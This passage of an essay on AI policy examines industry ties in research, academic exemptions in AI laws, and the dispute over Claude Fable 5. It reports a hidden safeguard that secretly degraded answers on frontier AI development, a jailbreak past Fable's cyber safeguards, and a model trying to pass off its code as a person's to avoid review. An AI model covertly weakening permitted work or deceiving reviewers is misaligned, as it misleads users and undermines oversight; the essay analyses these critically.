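When she wrote her article, Li was also building an AI startup, World Labs, which had raised $230 million by the time of the veto. The journalist Garrison Lovely points out in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that World Labs' investors included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill. Neither Fortune's description of Li as the author nor the members of Congress who cited her article mentioned the company. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, wrote that people viewed Li as "California's top AI academic and researcher".

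World Labs probably had little to fear from the bill, because training a single model above the threshold would have used more than 43 percent of the money it had raised. Andreessen Horowitz had more at stake through its other investments, but nobody has shown that it influenced what Li wrote.

Critics of the industry see cases like this as part of regulatory capture. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a paper for a June 2026 conference, Birhane, Angius and colleagues grouped the ways companies bend rules in their favour into 27 mechanisms, then found 249 instances in 100 news articles about AI. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that it harms the national interest. The paper also describes "academic capture", in which companies shape research through grants, sponsored doctorates and dual affiliations like Yann LeCun's.

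This research shows which arguments to expect from companies, but it can't show how often capture happens, as Birhane and colleagues acknowledge. Counting how often people say that regulation stifles innovation also doesn't show whether they are right, because a badly written law can stifle innovation even if every lobbyist says it will.

### How common company ties are

The most detailed recent measurement of industry ties comes from research on social media. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) collected 295 articles by 1,210 authors from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for the years in which each author had taken money from, worked for, or collaborated with staff at Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They counted an article as tied to industry if at least one author had such a link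 within the three to five years for which the journal asks authors to declare interests.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Articles with a company employee among the authors | 8% |
| Articles that declared a competing interest | 13% |
| Articles in which a reader could find any company tie | 20% |
| Articles with a tie that the authors or the researchers' search revealed | 49% |
| Articles with such a tie, among the 227 that declared no competing interests | 42% |
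| Individual authors with a tie | 21% |

Half of the articles had a tie, although only a fifth of the authors did, because an article counts as having a tie if any of its authors has one. If each author independently had a 21 percent chance of a tie, an article with three authors would have a 51 percent chance of including at least one author with a tie. But the ties were very concentrated. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79 percent of the years of company funding and collaboration, and those who had published six or more of the articles almost always had a tie.

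Among the academics who edited the articles, 34 percent had ties, and no article disclosed them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that only about one article in five had no authors, editors or reviewers with ties. That estimate is less certain because it relies on 82 reviewers who had let the journals publish their names.

The study may overcount some company ties and miss others. Its definition is broad enough that one paper written with a Microsoft researcher counts as a tie even for an article about Facebook. But public records are incomplete. When the team checked editors' published CVs, it found that public data had revealed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded them. Outsiders can't easily check the classifications because the team hasn't released its data, which it couldn't anonymize. The team declared its own ties, including a $50,000 Meta grant that named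 one of its members, who says he received none of the money.

Company ties were more common than average in studies of why users share misinformation, and less common in studies of how the platforms work. Callender described the same pattern in research that the tobacco industry funded. Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether the companies changed what scientists wanted to study or chose scientists whose interests already suited them.

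A company can bias the scientific literature just by choosing which scientists to fund. Suppose 100 honest researchers are evenly split over whether a product is harmful, and each publishes one paper a year. If a company funds only the 50 who think it harmless, and the money lets each of them publish three papers a year, they will publish 150 papers a year and the other side will publish 50. Three quarters of the papers will then favour the company, although nobody has changed their mind or acted dishonestly. A legislator who counts papers, or invites the most published experts to testify, will get a distorted picture.

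Open science doesn't necessarily correct this. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, argue that companies can use its methods to look more transparent than they are. One such method is preregistration, in which researchers publish their plans before they begin so that they can't quietly change them to suit the results. Meta and a group of academics preregistered studies of the 2020 American election. It later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which reduced such content while the studies were running. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this with fitting air filters to factories only while somebody measures the pollution. Meta may well have wanted to protect the election, but readers couldn't tell from the published plans that the platform under study wasn't the usual one.

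Expecting researchers to share data can also favour companies. A company decides which of its data to release, while independent researchers who obtain data from a platform often have to promise not to share it. Their work then looks less open, so a legislator who asks only whether a study followed open-science practices might trust the company's study more.

There is less evidence about AI research specifically. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) compared funding and the use of AI models in 104,226 scientific papers from 2018 to 2025. Publicly funded papers used open-weight models more often than papers with no identifiable funding, while papers whose authors had received cloud-computing credits from companies used them less often. This doesn't prove that the credits changed anyone's choice, because the scientists may have chosen closed models first and then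 applied for credits to pay for them. Nearly half of the papers also had no identifiable funder. But the pattern suggests that companies can draw scientists away from open models without any law, a danger to open science that SB 1047's academic opponents said less about.

### What disclosure can and cannot do

Nobody seems to have measured the company ties of the academics who signed for and against SB 1047, and the results could mislead if someone did. Hinton supported the bill, but the rule in the social media study would count him as tied to Google, which opposed it, because he worked there until 2023. Judging by employment alone, the rule would not count Li's tie to World Labs, which is the one people complained about, because World Labs isn't one of the study's four companies. It would not count her time at Google either, because she left in 2018.

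Li's company has no bearing on whether she was right about open models or the kill switch. A reader could settle much of this by checking what the bill said about copies outside the developer's control. Pelosi, however, cited Li's standing as an academic, and someone who relies on an expert's judgement in this way needs to know what else the expert does. Li and her editors could easily have mentioned World Labs in Fortune, which would have let members of Congress ask her about it or look for a second opinion.

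Disclosure also helps people who never read the argument closely. An editor can find a reviewer without ties, and a public funder can support research that companies neglect. Both depend on researchers declaring their ties. In a 2025 paper, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found more than a thousand people to whom Meta had publicly awarded research money or fellowships, but only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged the company's funding. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since one person can write several papers or none. They don't think most of these researchers were hiding anything, and many probably considered the money irrelevant to their work. Proposed remedies include repeated prompts from journals, a shared database of interests, and penalties for authors who fail to declare them.

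Even complete disclosure leaves out the studies nobody funded and the findings a company's own scientists couldn't publish. It also doesn't show how much a tie influenced someone, or in which direction. Disclosure can do harm if listeners dismiss an argument because the speaker declared a tie, since the people who know most about frontier models have usually worked for the companies that build them. A legislature that ignored everyone with a tie would have ignored Hinton and the employees who supported SB 1047, as well as the founders and investors who opposed it.

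## How the law separates academic research from company research

SB 1047 would have treated Stanford like a company if the university had trained a large enough model. Other laws separate academic from company research, but on different grounds: the institution, the purpose of the work, the researchers' freedom to publish, or the size of the model and its developer. The same work can therefore be exempt under one law and fully regulated under another.

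### The American export rule on fundamental research

In the early 1980s American officials worried that the Soviet bloc was using American technology to strengthen its armed forces. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study, chaired by Dale Corson of Cornell, found that a significant amount of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open publication had contributed little. The Reagan administration then set out its policy in a directive, NSDD-189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985).

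Under NSDD-189, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories, the funding agency is to classify it, and to make that decision before awarding the grant. Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The directive distinguishes it from proprietary research and industrial development, whose results companies ordinarily keep to themselves. So the directive mentions privately funded company research mainly as an example of what it doesn't protect.

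The directive also allowed other restrictions that a statute provided for. This exception is wide because Congress controls exports by statute. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described academics' relief at the directive but warned that it contained a loophole.

The policy also shaped the Export Administration Regulations, which control the transfer of sensitive technology and software to foreigners. Under these regulations, an "export" can take place inside the United States, for example when an engineer explains a controlled technology to a foreign colleague. The current exemption, in section 734.8 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations, *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, covers technology and software from research that the researchers intend to publish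 and on which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Under the bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the intention to publish is enough, even if no journal accepts the paper.

Legally, researchers intend to publish only if they are free to do so without restriction. A patent review doesn't count as a restriction if it delays publication only temporarily, and neither does a sponsor's check that a paper doesn't accidentally reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied. Google's "sensitive topics" review probably would have counted as a restriction, because lawyers and public relations staff could object to a paper's conclusions. The practical effect might have been small, since much technology needs no export licence even when the regulations apply to it.

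Suppose a company's scientists invent a new way of training AI models. Their results can move in and out of the exemption:

1. While the scientists intend to publish and the company leaves them free to, the results are exempt.
2. If the company decides to keep the method secret, the export regulations apply from that decision on.
3. If the company later removes every restriction on publication, the results count as fundamental research again.

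Closed models that a company sells, such as the two Anthropic models in the June 2026 export order, don't qualify because the company doesn't intend to publish them.

An older version of *Information resulting from fundamental research*, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, classified research by where the researcher worked. Research at an accredited American university was "normally" considered fundamental, though it could lose that status if the university accepted a sponsor's restrictions on publication. Company research had no such presumption and counted only "at such time and to the extent that" the company's scientists were free to publish without restriction or delay for proprietary reasons. The same test applied to researchers working anywhere else except federal laboratories.

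The Bureau of Industry and Security removed these separate categories in 2016. In *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, it said it was making the definitions clearer and more consistent with the rules on arms exports. The bureau now applies much the same test to companies and universities, which is roughly what people who want to extend research freedom to companies ask for. But the test requires that researchers be free to publish their results, and many company laboratories can't meet that requirement. It resembles the condition that researchers may publish results their employer dislikes, although regulators don't check whether researchers chose the question or disclosed their interests.

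The rule can penalise caution. Microsoft's team published its findings on AI-designed toxins but put the riskiest data and code under managed access, with nondisclosure terms. On a plain reading, the withheld material was no longer "intended to be published", so the export regulations could apply to it. If the team had planned to post everything online, all of it could have been exempt.

### Exemptions and thresholds in three AI laws

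The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains two research exemptions, and neither mentions universities. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A company can use this exemption for a model that only its scientists use, but a university can't use it for a model it sells access to. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but not tests in real-world conditions.

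These exemptions depend on the purpose and stage of the work. They don't require publication, so a company can develop a model in secret for years and still benefit from Article 2(8). But the largest models aren't fully exempt. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that threshold.

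New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does name universities. It requires large developers to publish safety protocols. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Act applies if anyone develops, deploys or operates the model even partly in New York. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

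The New York State Senate's *Exceptions* (2026) exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York "to the extent" that they engage in academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium through which New York universities share computing power. The exemption therefore depends first on the institution and then on the purpose of its work. Columbia could use it for research but probably not for a commercial chatbot. Stanford apparently couldn't use it even for the same research if people operated its model in New York. State universities may not need the exemption, because Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* (2026) defines a "person" by a list that ends with "any other nongovernmental organization".

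Before the amendment, the exemption applied only if academics' work was not later transferred, according to PYMNTS. The amended exemption has no such condition. Suppose a university trains a frontier model as academic research and then sells it to a startup. The university would be exempt, and the startup could argue that it isn't a frontier developer because it never trained the model. A regulator could reply that any further training by the startup brings it under the law, since the computing total includes the original run and later modifications. The legislature could have prevented this dispute by making whoever takes over a model responsible for it.

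California's SB 53 uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds as New York but has no academic exemption, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. All frontier developers have some duties under SB 53, and large ones have more. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year.

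SB 53's requirements depend on size. The law doesn't cover most professors, because they can't afford to train a frontier model. But a private university that did train one would be a frontier developer, and it could easily be a large one if its tuition fees, grants and hospital income count as revenue.

Congress may still change how these state laws work. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reworked version of one federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would override only state AI laws less strict than the federal one. Whether the New York exemption survived would then depend on how strict Congress was with universities.

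### The same training run under each law

Suppose four developers in New York each train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and make it available in California and the European Union. The first is an accredited private university that posts its paper, data, code and weights. The second is a company that posts the weights but keeps its methods secret. The third is a company that binds its staff with nondisclosure agreements and sells access to a closed model. The fourth is a professor at the university who also works for a company. She trains the model on the company's computers, and the company can stop her from publishing. The university and the companies each have more than $500 million in revenue.

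| Law and what it depends on | University that publishes | Company that releases weights | Company under nondisclosure agreements | Professor with dual affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export rule: openness | Exempt | Exempt for what it means to publish, but not for its secret methods | Not exempt | Not exempt while the company can stop publication |
| EU AI Act: purpose and stage | Largely exempt before release, and afterwards only if the model serves science alone or isn't on the market | Largely exempt before release, then regulated | Largely exempt until it sells access, then regulated | Same as for any company |
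| RAISE Act: institution and purpose | Exempt | Regulated | Regulated | The company is regulated; research she does for the university is exempt |
| SB 53: size | Regulated | Regulated | Regulated | The company is regulated |

Of the four rules, only the export rule clearly favours the company that releases weights over its secretive rival. The EU excuses developers of some open-source models from paperwork, but not if the model poses systemic risk. This company's model is presumed to pose such a risk because it used twenty times as much computing power as the EU threshold.

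The university's position in Europe is the least certain. Once anyone can download the weights, the university can't ensure that people use them only for science. EU law defines putting a model on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, so the university could still argue that giving the model away as research doesn't count. A court might accept this argument for a single release but doubt it if a company had paid for the project and planned to use the result.

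The professor's university title doesn't help the company that employs her under any of these laws. If she ran the same training at the university, with no restrictions on publication, the laws would treat her as they treat the university. This gives a company some reason to move work to a university. It could donate the computing time, let her publish, and hire her team afterwards. Much of this would be ordinary academic collaboration, and the public would at least see the results. A regulator would still want to know who chose the project and who could use the model before publication.

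### What American courts protect

A constitutional right would protect researchers more securely than a statutory exemption, which a legislature can repeal. But the US First Amendment, which protects free speech, restrains governments, not private employers. A company scientist whose manager suppresses her paper generally has no constitutional claim against the company. She has to rely on her contract or particular statutes, such as the whistleblower rules in SB 53. Professors at private universities can't use the First Amendment against their employers either, although their contracts often promise them academic freedom.

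Companies have free-speech rights against the government. A 2022 Florida law, the Individual Freedom Act, restricted what employers could promote about race and sex in mandatory workplace meetings. Honeyfund.com, a wedding-registry company, challenged that part of the law, and in 2024 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, ruled that it violated the First Amendment. The company won the right to choose what its employees had to listen to, but the ruling gave employees no right to contradict it. An AI company could likewise win a free-speech case against a safety law and still censor its own scientists.

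Another part of the Florida law bars professors at public universities from endorsing in class any of eight ideas about race, sex and national origin, such as the idea that a person's race makes him inherently racist. They may still discuss and criticise these ideas. A professor who refuses to change a lecture can lose her job, and a university that knowingly fails to correct a violation can lose part of its funding. The University of South Florida stood to lose about $73 million, or 15 percent of its state appropriations. Professors and students sued, and a district court blocked enforcement at universities in November 2022. A divided Eleventh Circuit panel upheld that decision in *Pernell v. Lamb* on 7 July 2026.

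In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution doesn't protect public employees from discipline for what they say as part of their official duties. The case concerned a prosecutor's internal memo that criticised a search warrant. The Court expressly declined to decide whether the same rule applies to professors at public universities. Teaching and writing papers are part of their official duties, so if the rule did apply, they would have almost no constitutional protection for either.

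The Eleventh Circuit refused to apply the *Garcetti* rule to Florida's ban. Judge Britt Grant reasoned that the Supreme Court's cases on public employees let managers discipline individuals who disrupt their offices, but Florida's legislature doesn't employ the professors and had banned certain views in advance at every public university. She added that academic freedom would become a "nullity" if *Garcetti* covered all scholarship and teaching. She cited supporting rulings from five other appeals courts.

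Florida had argued that the professors' classroom speech belongs to the state because the state pays them. Grant rejected this argument, calling it a "salary-for-speech rule." But the rule roughly describes the position of a company scientist, whose employer can usually decide what she publishes on its behalf.

The victory also gives professors less protection than it might seem to. The Eleventh Circuit had held in 1991 that academic freedom isn't an independent First Amendment right, and that the University of Alabama could stop a professor from adding his religious views to physiology classes. Grant kept that approach, in which courts weigh academic freedom together with the university's authority over its courses. She admitted that the Supreme Court has praised academic freedom far more often than it has defined it, and quoted a law professor who wrote that the doctrine "floats in the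 law".

Florida asked the Supreme Court in October 2026 to review the decision, under the name *Florida Board of Governors v. Pernell*. The American Center for Law and Justice, a conservative advocacy group, supports Florida and argues that when a state hires someone to teach its course, the state is the speaker. ACLJ (2026) also notes that a dissenting judge, Barbara Lagoa, would have left the choice to elected representatives. Thirteen state attorneys general filed a brief for Florida in November, when the Court had not yet decided whether to hear the case, according to JNS's *Attorneys general from 13 states cite campus Jew-hatred in Supreme Court fight*. The ban is not being enforced for now, and Florida State University's *Important Policies and Procedures Memo (2025-26)* says the university won't apply its own version unless a court changes the position.

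In October another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, cleared the way for a Mississippi law that restricts diversity programmes and the discussion of "divisive concepts" in public education. But the court said the law didn't apply to scholarly activities, as the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026) reports. The decision therefore threatens research less than the headline might suggest.

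Even a complete victory for the Florida professors would do little for someone who opposes an AI safety law, because their case concerns a ban on opinions, and a rule on securing powerful models doesn't ban opinions. If the Supreme Court instead accepted the broadest form of Florida's argument, professors at public universities could lose protection that company scientists never had.

### Exemptions and hazard

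The obvious objection to exempting universities is that a model's danger doesn't depend on who trained it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* states that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". Exempting every academic project, however risky, is hard to reconcile with that.

A defender of the New York exemption can answer that universities rarely sell models to millions of people, already have ethics boards, and train very few frontier models. A university with 1,000 AI chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need almost eight years to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An exemption that nobody can use does no harm, but it also does little for academics. With 20,000 such chips, however, a consortium could reach the threshold in under five months. If New York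 keeps expanding its shared computing, the exemption could become important just as academic models become powerful enough to need oversight.

SB 53 uses a threshold based on computing power, so nobody has to decide who counts as an academic. The threshold leaves out nearly all university research without mentioning universities, and a professor who builds a frontier model has the same basic duties as a company. Officials can also estimate computing power before training begins, when nobody can yet know what the model will be able to do.

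But a computing threshold misses small models that may be just as dangerous, as Newsom objected when he vetoed SB 1047. A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as training methods improve. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability halved each year, a model as capable as one that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 5 × 10²⁵ in three years, and neither state's law would cover it.

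The revenue threshold has even less to do with hazard. Two companies could train identical models, and the one with $600 million in revenue would have more duties than the one with $400 million. Legislators can argue that small companies can less easily afford lawyers and compliance staff. That is a good reason to spare them paperwork, but a weak reason to exempt them from security measures if the model is dangerous.

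Legislators could instead list particular hazards, as the scientists who proposed controls on pathogen data want to do. The old export rule, for example, excluded certain encryption software from the fundamental research exemption, including mass-market programs with keys longer than 64 bits, so research status alone didn't free the software from control. A list of hazards would cover small models and apply equally to professors and companies. But officials would have to keep it up to date, and one that is too broad could stop a lot of harmless research.

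A state could combine size thresholds with hazard lists by applying its general safety duties above a computing threshold and adding a short list of dangerous data and abilities for smaller models. Universities might still deserve help with the paperwork, or a public office to test their models, but they would have to secure a dangerous model as carefully as a company does.

The export rule needs a smaller change. Researchers who voluntarily submit a paper to the US government before publication already keep the exemption if they follow the review when they release the work. Regulators could extend this to safety reviews by independent experts. Researchers could then withhold a dangerous detail on the reviewers' advice and keep the exemption for the rest of their work. A company that withheld results to protect its profits would still lose the exemption.

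## Claude Fable 5 and the researchers who lost access to it

Export rules usually affect researchers by restricting what they publish or share with foreign colleagues. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used them to take away a tool researchers already had, an AI model called Claude Fable 5. Three days earlier Anthropic, which makes the model, had restricted its use for some AI research. Anthropic defended its own restriction that month and then opposed the department's.

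### From the launch to the return

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its launch report on abilities and risks, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners that defend important software, and released Fable 5 to everyone with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests. If a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user saw a notice.

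| Date in 2026 | What happened | What an outside researcher could use |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 | Fable 5, with a hidden limit on frontier AI development |
| 10–11 June | Anthropic apologised and made the limit visible | Fable 5, with a visible limit |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon told senior officials about a weakness in Fable's safeguards | The same |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern time | The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone | Anthropic's other models |
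| 15 June | Security experts published an open letter against the order | The same |
| 26 June | The department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again | The same, unless her employer was on the list |
| 30 June | The department lifted the controls on both models | The same, until the next day |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 with new safeguards | Fable 5, with more requests going to Opus 4.8 |

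Fable 5 was online for three days, then offline for nearly three weeks. A scientist who ran an experiment with it on 9 June and repeated the experiment on 2 July would have used two different systems, both called Fable 5.

### The hidden limit on AI research

The limit that caused the first dispute appeared on page 13 of the system card. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an Interconnects essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes the original. The limit covered requests for help with "frontier LLM (large language model) development". Anthropic's examples were the design of AI chips, the infrastructure that spreads training over many machines, and the systems for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

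Fable would still answer these requests itself rather than pass them to another model, but it would answer less well, and the change would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic planned to weaken the answers by altering the user's request, adjusting the model's internal activity while it answered, or giving the model a small amount of extra training.

Anthropic said it acted because it was worried about the overall pace of AI development, though it was unsure how serious the risk was. It particularly feared speeding up developers whose systems were as dangerous as its own but who might not have "commensurate safeguards". Its terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to build competing models, but an unscrupulous developer could ignore them.

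*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that the limit would affect 0.03 percent of traffic. Those requests would have come from a small group. If people who work on training large models sent 0.1 percent of all requests, and all the affected requests were theirs, the limit would have weakened the answers to 30 percent of their requests.

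A hidden limit is worse for a scientist than a refusal because it can spoil her results. A doctoral student might have asked Fable to program two ways of training a model so that she could compare them. If only the first request looked like frontier development, the safeguard would have weakened only that code. She might then have published a finding that the second method worked better, when the safeguard had caused the difference. Someone testing how good Fable was at AI research might likewise have reported that the model was less capable, and so less worrying, than it was. Anyone who had read page 13 would have known that this could happen, but could not have known when it did.

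Lambert wrote that a model which becomes less intelligent without telling him is "categorically misaligned", meaning that it doesn't do what the people relying on it intend. Anthropic's own risk assessment gives his claim some support, because it lists undermining research at other well-funded AI developers among the harms a misaligned Fable might cause. The hidden safeguard would have done something similar by design.

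### Lambert, Ball and Howard

Lambert, who had recently led work on open models at the nonprofit institute AI2, called the policy "anti-science" and therefore anti-safety, Goldman reported. He didn't dispute Anthropic's right to restrict its product. He objected most to the inconsistency, since the company openly sent biology questions to an older model and could have done the same with AI research. He suspected that the hidden restriction served mainly to protect Anthropic's market position.

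Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought this "secret sabotage" made it much more believable that companies had exaggerated AI safety concerns to justify monopoly. Any company that warns the public about dangerous models loses some of the public's trust in those warnings when one of its safety measures also hinders its competitors.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic was allowing itself to use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. He argued that the frontier would therefore keep advancing and power would become more unequal. The system card supports his claim about Anthropic's own use, since its examples include staff investigating a new way to steer a model's behaviour.

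Howard's objection is hard to answer if the worry is the overall pace of AI. The leading company sets the frontier, so slowing only its followers doesn't slow the frontier much. It might give the leader less reason to hurry, but a few days before the launch, Anthropic had said that it wouldn't pause on its own, according to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Anthropic could argue that it knows its own safeguards and can't vouch for anyone else's. That is reasonable, although outsiders mostly have to take the company's word about those safeguards. The system card also records that Mythos 5 once tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review.

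The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended the limit but not the secrecy. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he wrote that Anthropic had "fully legitimate reasons" to keep others from building frontier models with Fable, even if the reasons were partly competitive. This seems right as a matter of commercial liberty, because a firm doesn't have to help its rivals and needs no safety argument to refuse. Anthropic gave one anyway, which invited people to ask why the argument didn't apply to its own laboratory.

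### Visible but still in force

Anthropic backed down within about a day and apologised. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8, and the user would be told each time. Programmers who connect their own software to Fable would get a refusal and the reason for it.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation of its original choice. Users who can see when a limit takes effect can reword their requests until one gets through, so a visible limit has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden limit can be narrower, so it interferes with fewer harmless requests. Anthropic had wanted to launch quickly and chose the hidden limit. When it reversed that decision, it warned that users might see more false alarms.

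The change made the limit visible and probably also wider. The student comparing two training methods would now know which code Opus 4.8 had written, and could ask it to write both halves, but she might also run into the limit more often. One reader of Lambert's newsletter said the classifier had flagged a question about an obscure research paper from 2012. Because the limit was visible, he could at least notice and complain. While it was hidden, nobody outside Anthropic could have checked the figure of 0.03 percent.

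Willison welcomed the notices but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert proposed a programme to give academics and nonprofit researchers access without the safeguards. He thought the only valid objection was Anthropic's wish to control frontier AI, and that checking who the customers were would address it. Anthropic was already planning a similar programme for biology, which would give vetted users with beneficial projects access to Mythos 5's full abilities.

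A programme for AI researchers would be harder to run than he suggests, because professors often work with or for companies. A researcher with a dual affiliation could take what she learned to a rival firm without breaking any of her university's rules. That is a reason to ask applicants about their other posts, but not to refuse them all.

### The Commerce Department's order

The second restriction began with a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. According to Keeping Pace News' *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*, Amazon told senior officials about it on a Thursday evening, and the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic the next day.

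The department cited national security. Its letter required a licence before any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, could have access to either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reported that the order took effect immediately and that Anthropic had no reliable way to check who all its users were. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, said in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* that he believes officials wanted this result all along.

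If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American professor could have kept using Fable while her doctoral student from India, working on the same project, lost access. Treating colleagues differently by nationality fits badly with Merton's norm of universalism, though export law has long done this with other technology.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company had reviewed a demonstration that exposed a few minor, previously known software flaws, which it said other public models could also find. It argued that perfect safeguards probably aren't possible for any developer today, and that nobody could release new models if one narrow weakness were enough to recall one.

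The government had a stronger case than it made publicly. As the Center for AI Safety pointed out, Anthropic itself had judged the version without safeguards too dangerous for general release. If people could easily get around the safeguards, the public would in effect have had that version. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how easily and how far people could do so, and the public could check neither account. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the problem small, while officials didn't explain why they thought it was large. The two were also in court over the Pentagon's treatment of the company, so a suspicious observer could question the motives of both.

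The order also applied export law beyond its usual scope. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog raises the question of whether a company exports anything when a person abroad types a question and gets a reply, since the model never leaves the company's computers. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of the law unprecedented. Fable and Mythos didn't qualify for the fundamental research exemption because they were closed models. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

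### The "Free Fable" letter

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, led the open letter of 15 June, which appeared on a website called Free Fable. The signatories asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the national cyber director to reverse the order. They included employees of Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom and academics from Johns Hopkins and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, according to Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026). Most of the other people named in the reports run or founded security companies.

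Reports disagree on the number of signatures. Defense One reported "30-plus", Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted more than 40 by the evening before publication, and the website Corsummit (2026) reported over 300. More people may have signed later, but Corsummit gives its figure for 15 June itself, which doesn't fit the other reports.

The signatories argued that the government had taken the best models away from defenders, unsettled the market and endangered America's lead in AI, without a real risk to justify it. They said GPT-5.5, older Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi could do much the same things. They wanted officials to consult industry and academia, make rules through a democratic process, enforce them openly, allow time to fix problems, and restrict models only to the "minimal extent necessary".

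The signatories' proposals for better procedure are convincing whatever one thinks of Fable, but their account of what defenders lost is weaker. They praised Fable's protections as so aggressive that security experts joked about them on launch day. This is consistent with Anthropic's tests, in which Fable performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as Opus 4.8, the model that answered once a classifier stepped in. Opus 4.8 stayed online throughout, so a security team that had only Fable lost little for work the classifiers recognised as cybersecurity. It did lose a better model for ordinary programming, which also matters for safe software.

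The partners who used Mythos 5 lost much more. Scientific American cites Mozilla as saying that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, helped its team find 271 flaws, which the team then fixed in one version of the Firefox browser. This is good evidence for giving trusted defenders a powerful model, but it doesn't help much in judging whether the public needed Fable, because only vetted organisations could use Mythos Preview.

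If rival models can find the same flaws, attackers gained little from the weakness in Fable, but defenders could use those models instead. Bruce Schneier, a security expert affiliated with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, made a more careful version of the argument. The center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026) quotes him as calling Fable an incremental improvement. He assumed that other leading models were at most a few months behind and open ones less than a year behind. On those estimates, a ban gains some time. The value of that time depends on how many flaws defenders can repair before other models catch up, and with which tools.

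None of the reported arguments was based on academic freedom. The academics signed as security experts and, like the executives who signed with them, wanted the tool for defence. They made their case candidly, with claims about risk that officials could test.

### Whether academic freedom includes access to a company's model

Neither the 1915 declaration nor the 1940 statement obliges an outsider to supply a professor with anything. A private observatory that turns down an astronomer's request for telescope time does not violate her academic freedom. On this view, Anthropic does not violate a researcher's academic freedom by refusing to serve her, even though she loses a useful product.

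Lambert replies that a model like Fable has become one of the "tools needed to do the trade". He thinks science advances because many independent people test one another's ideas, and that it can't advance that way inside a few companies. Opponents of bans on tobacco industry funding argued similarly that a scientist without means can't pursue her question.

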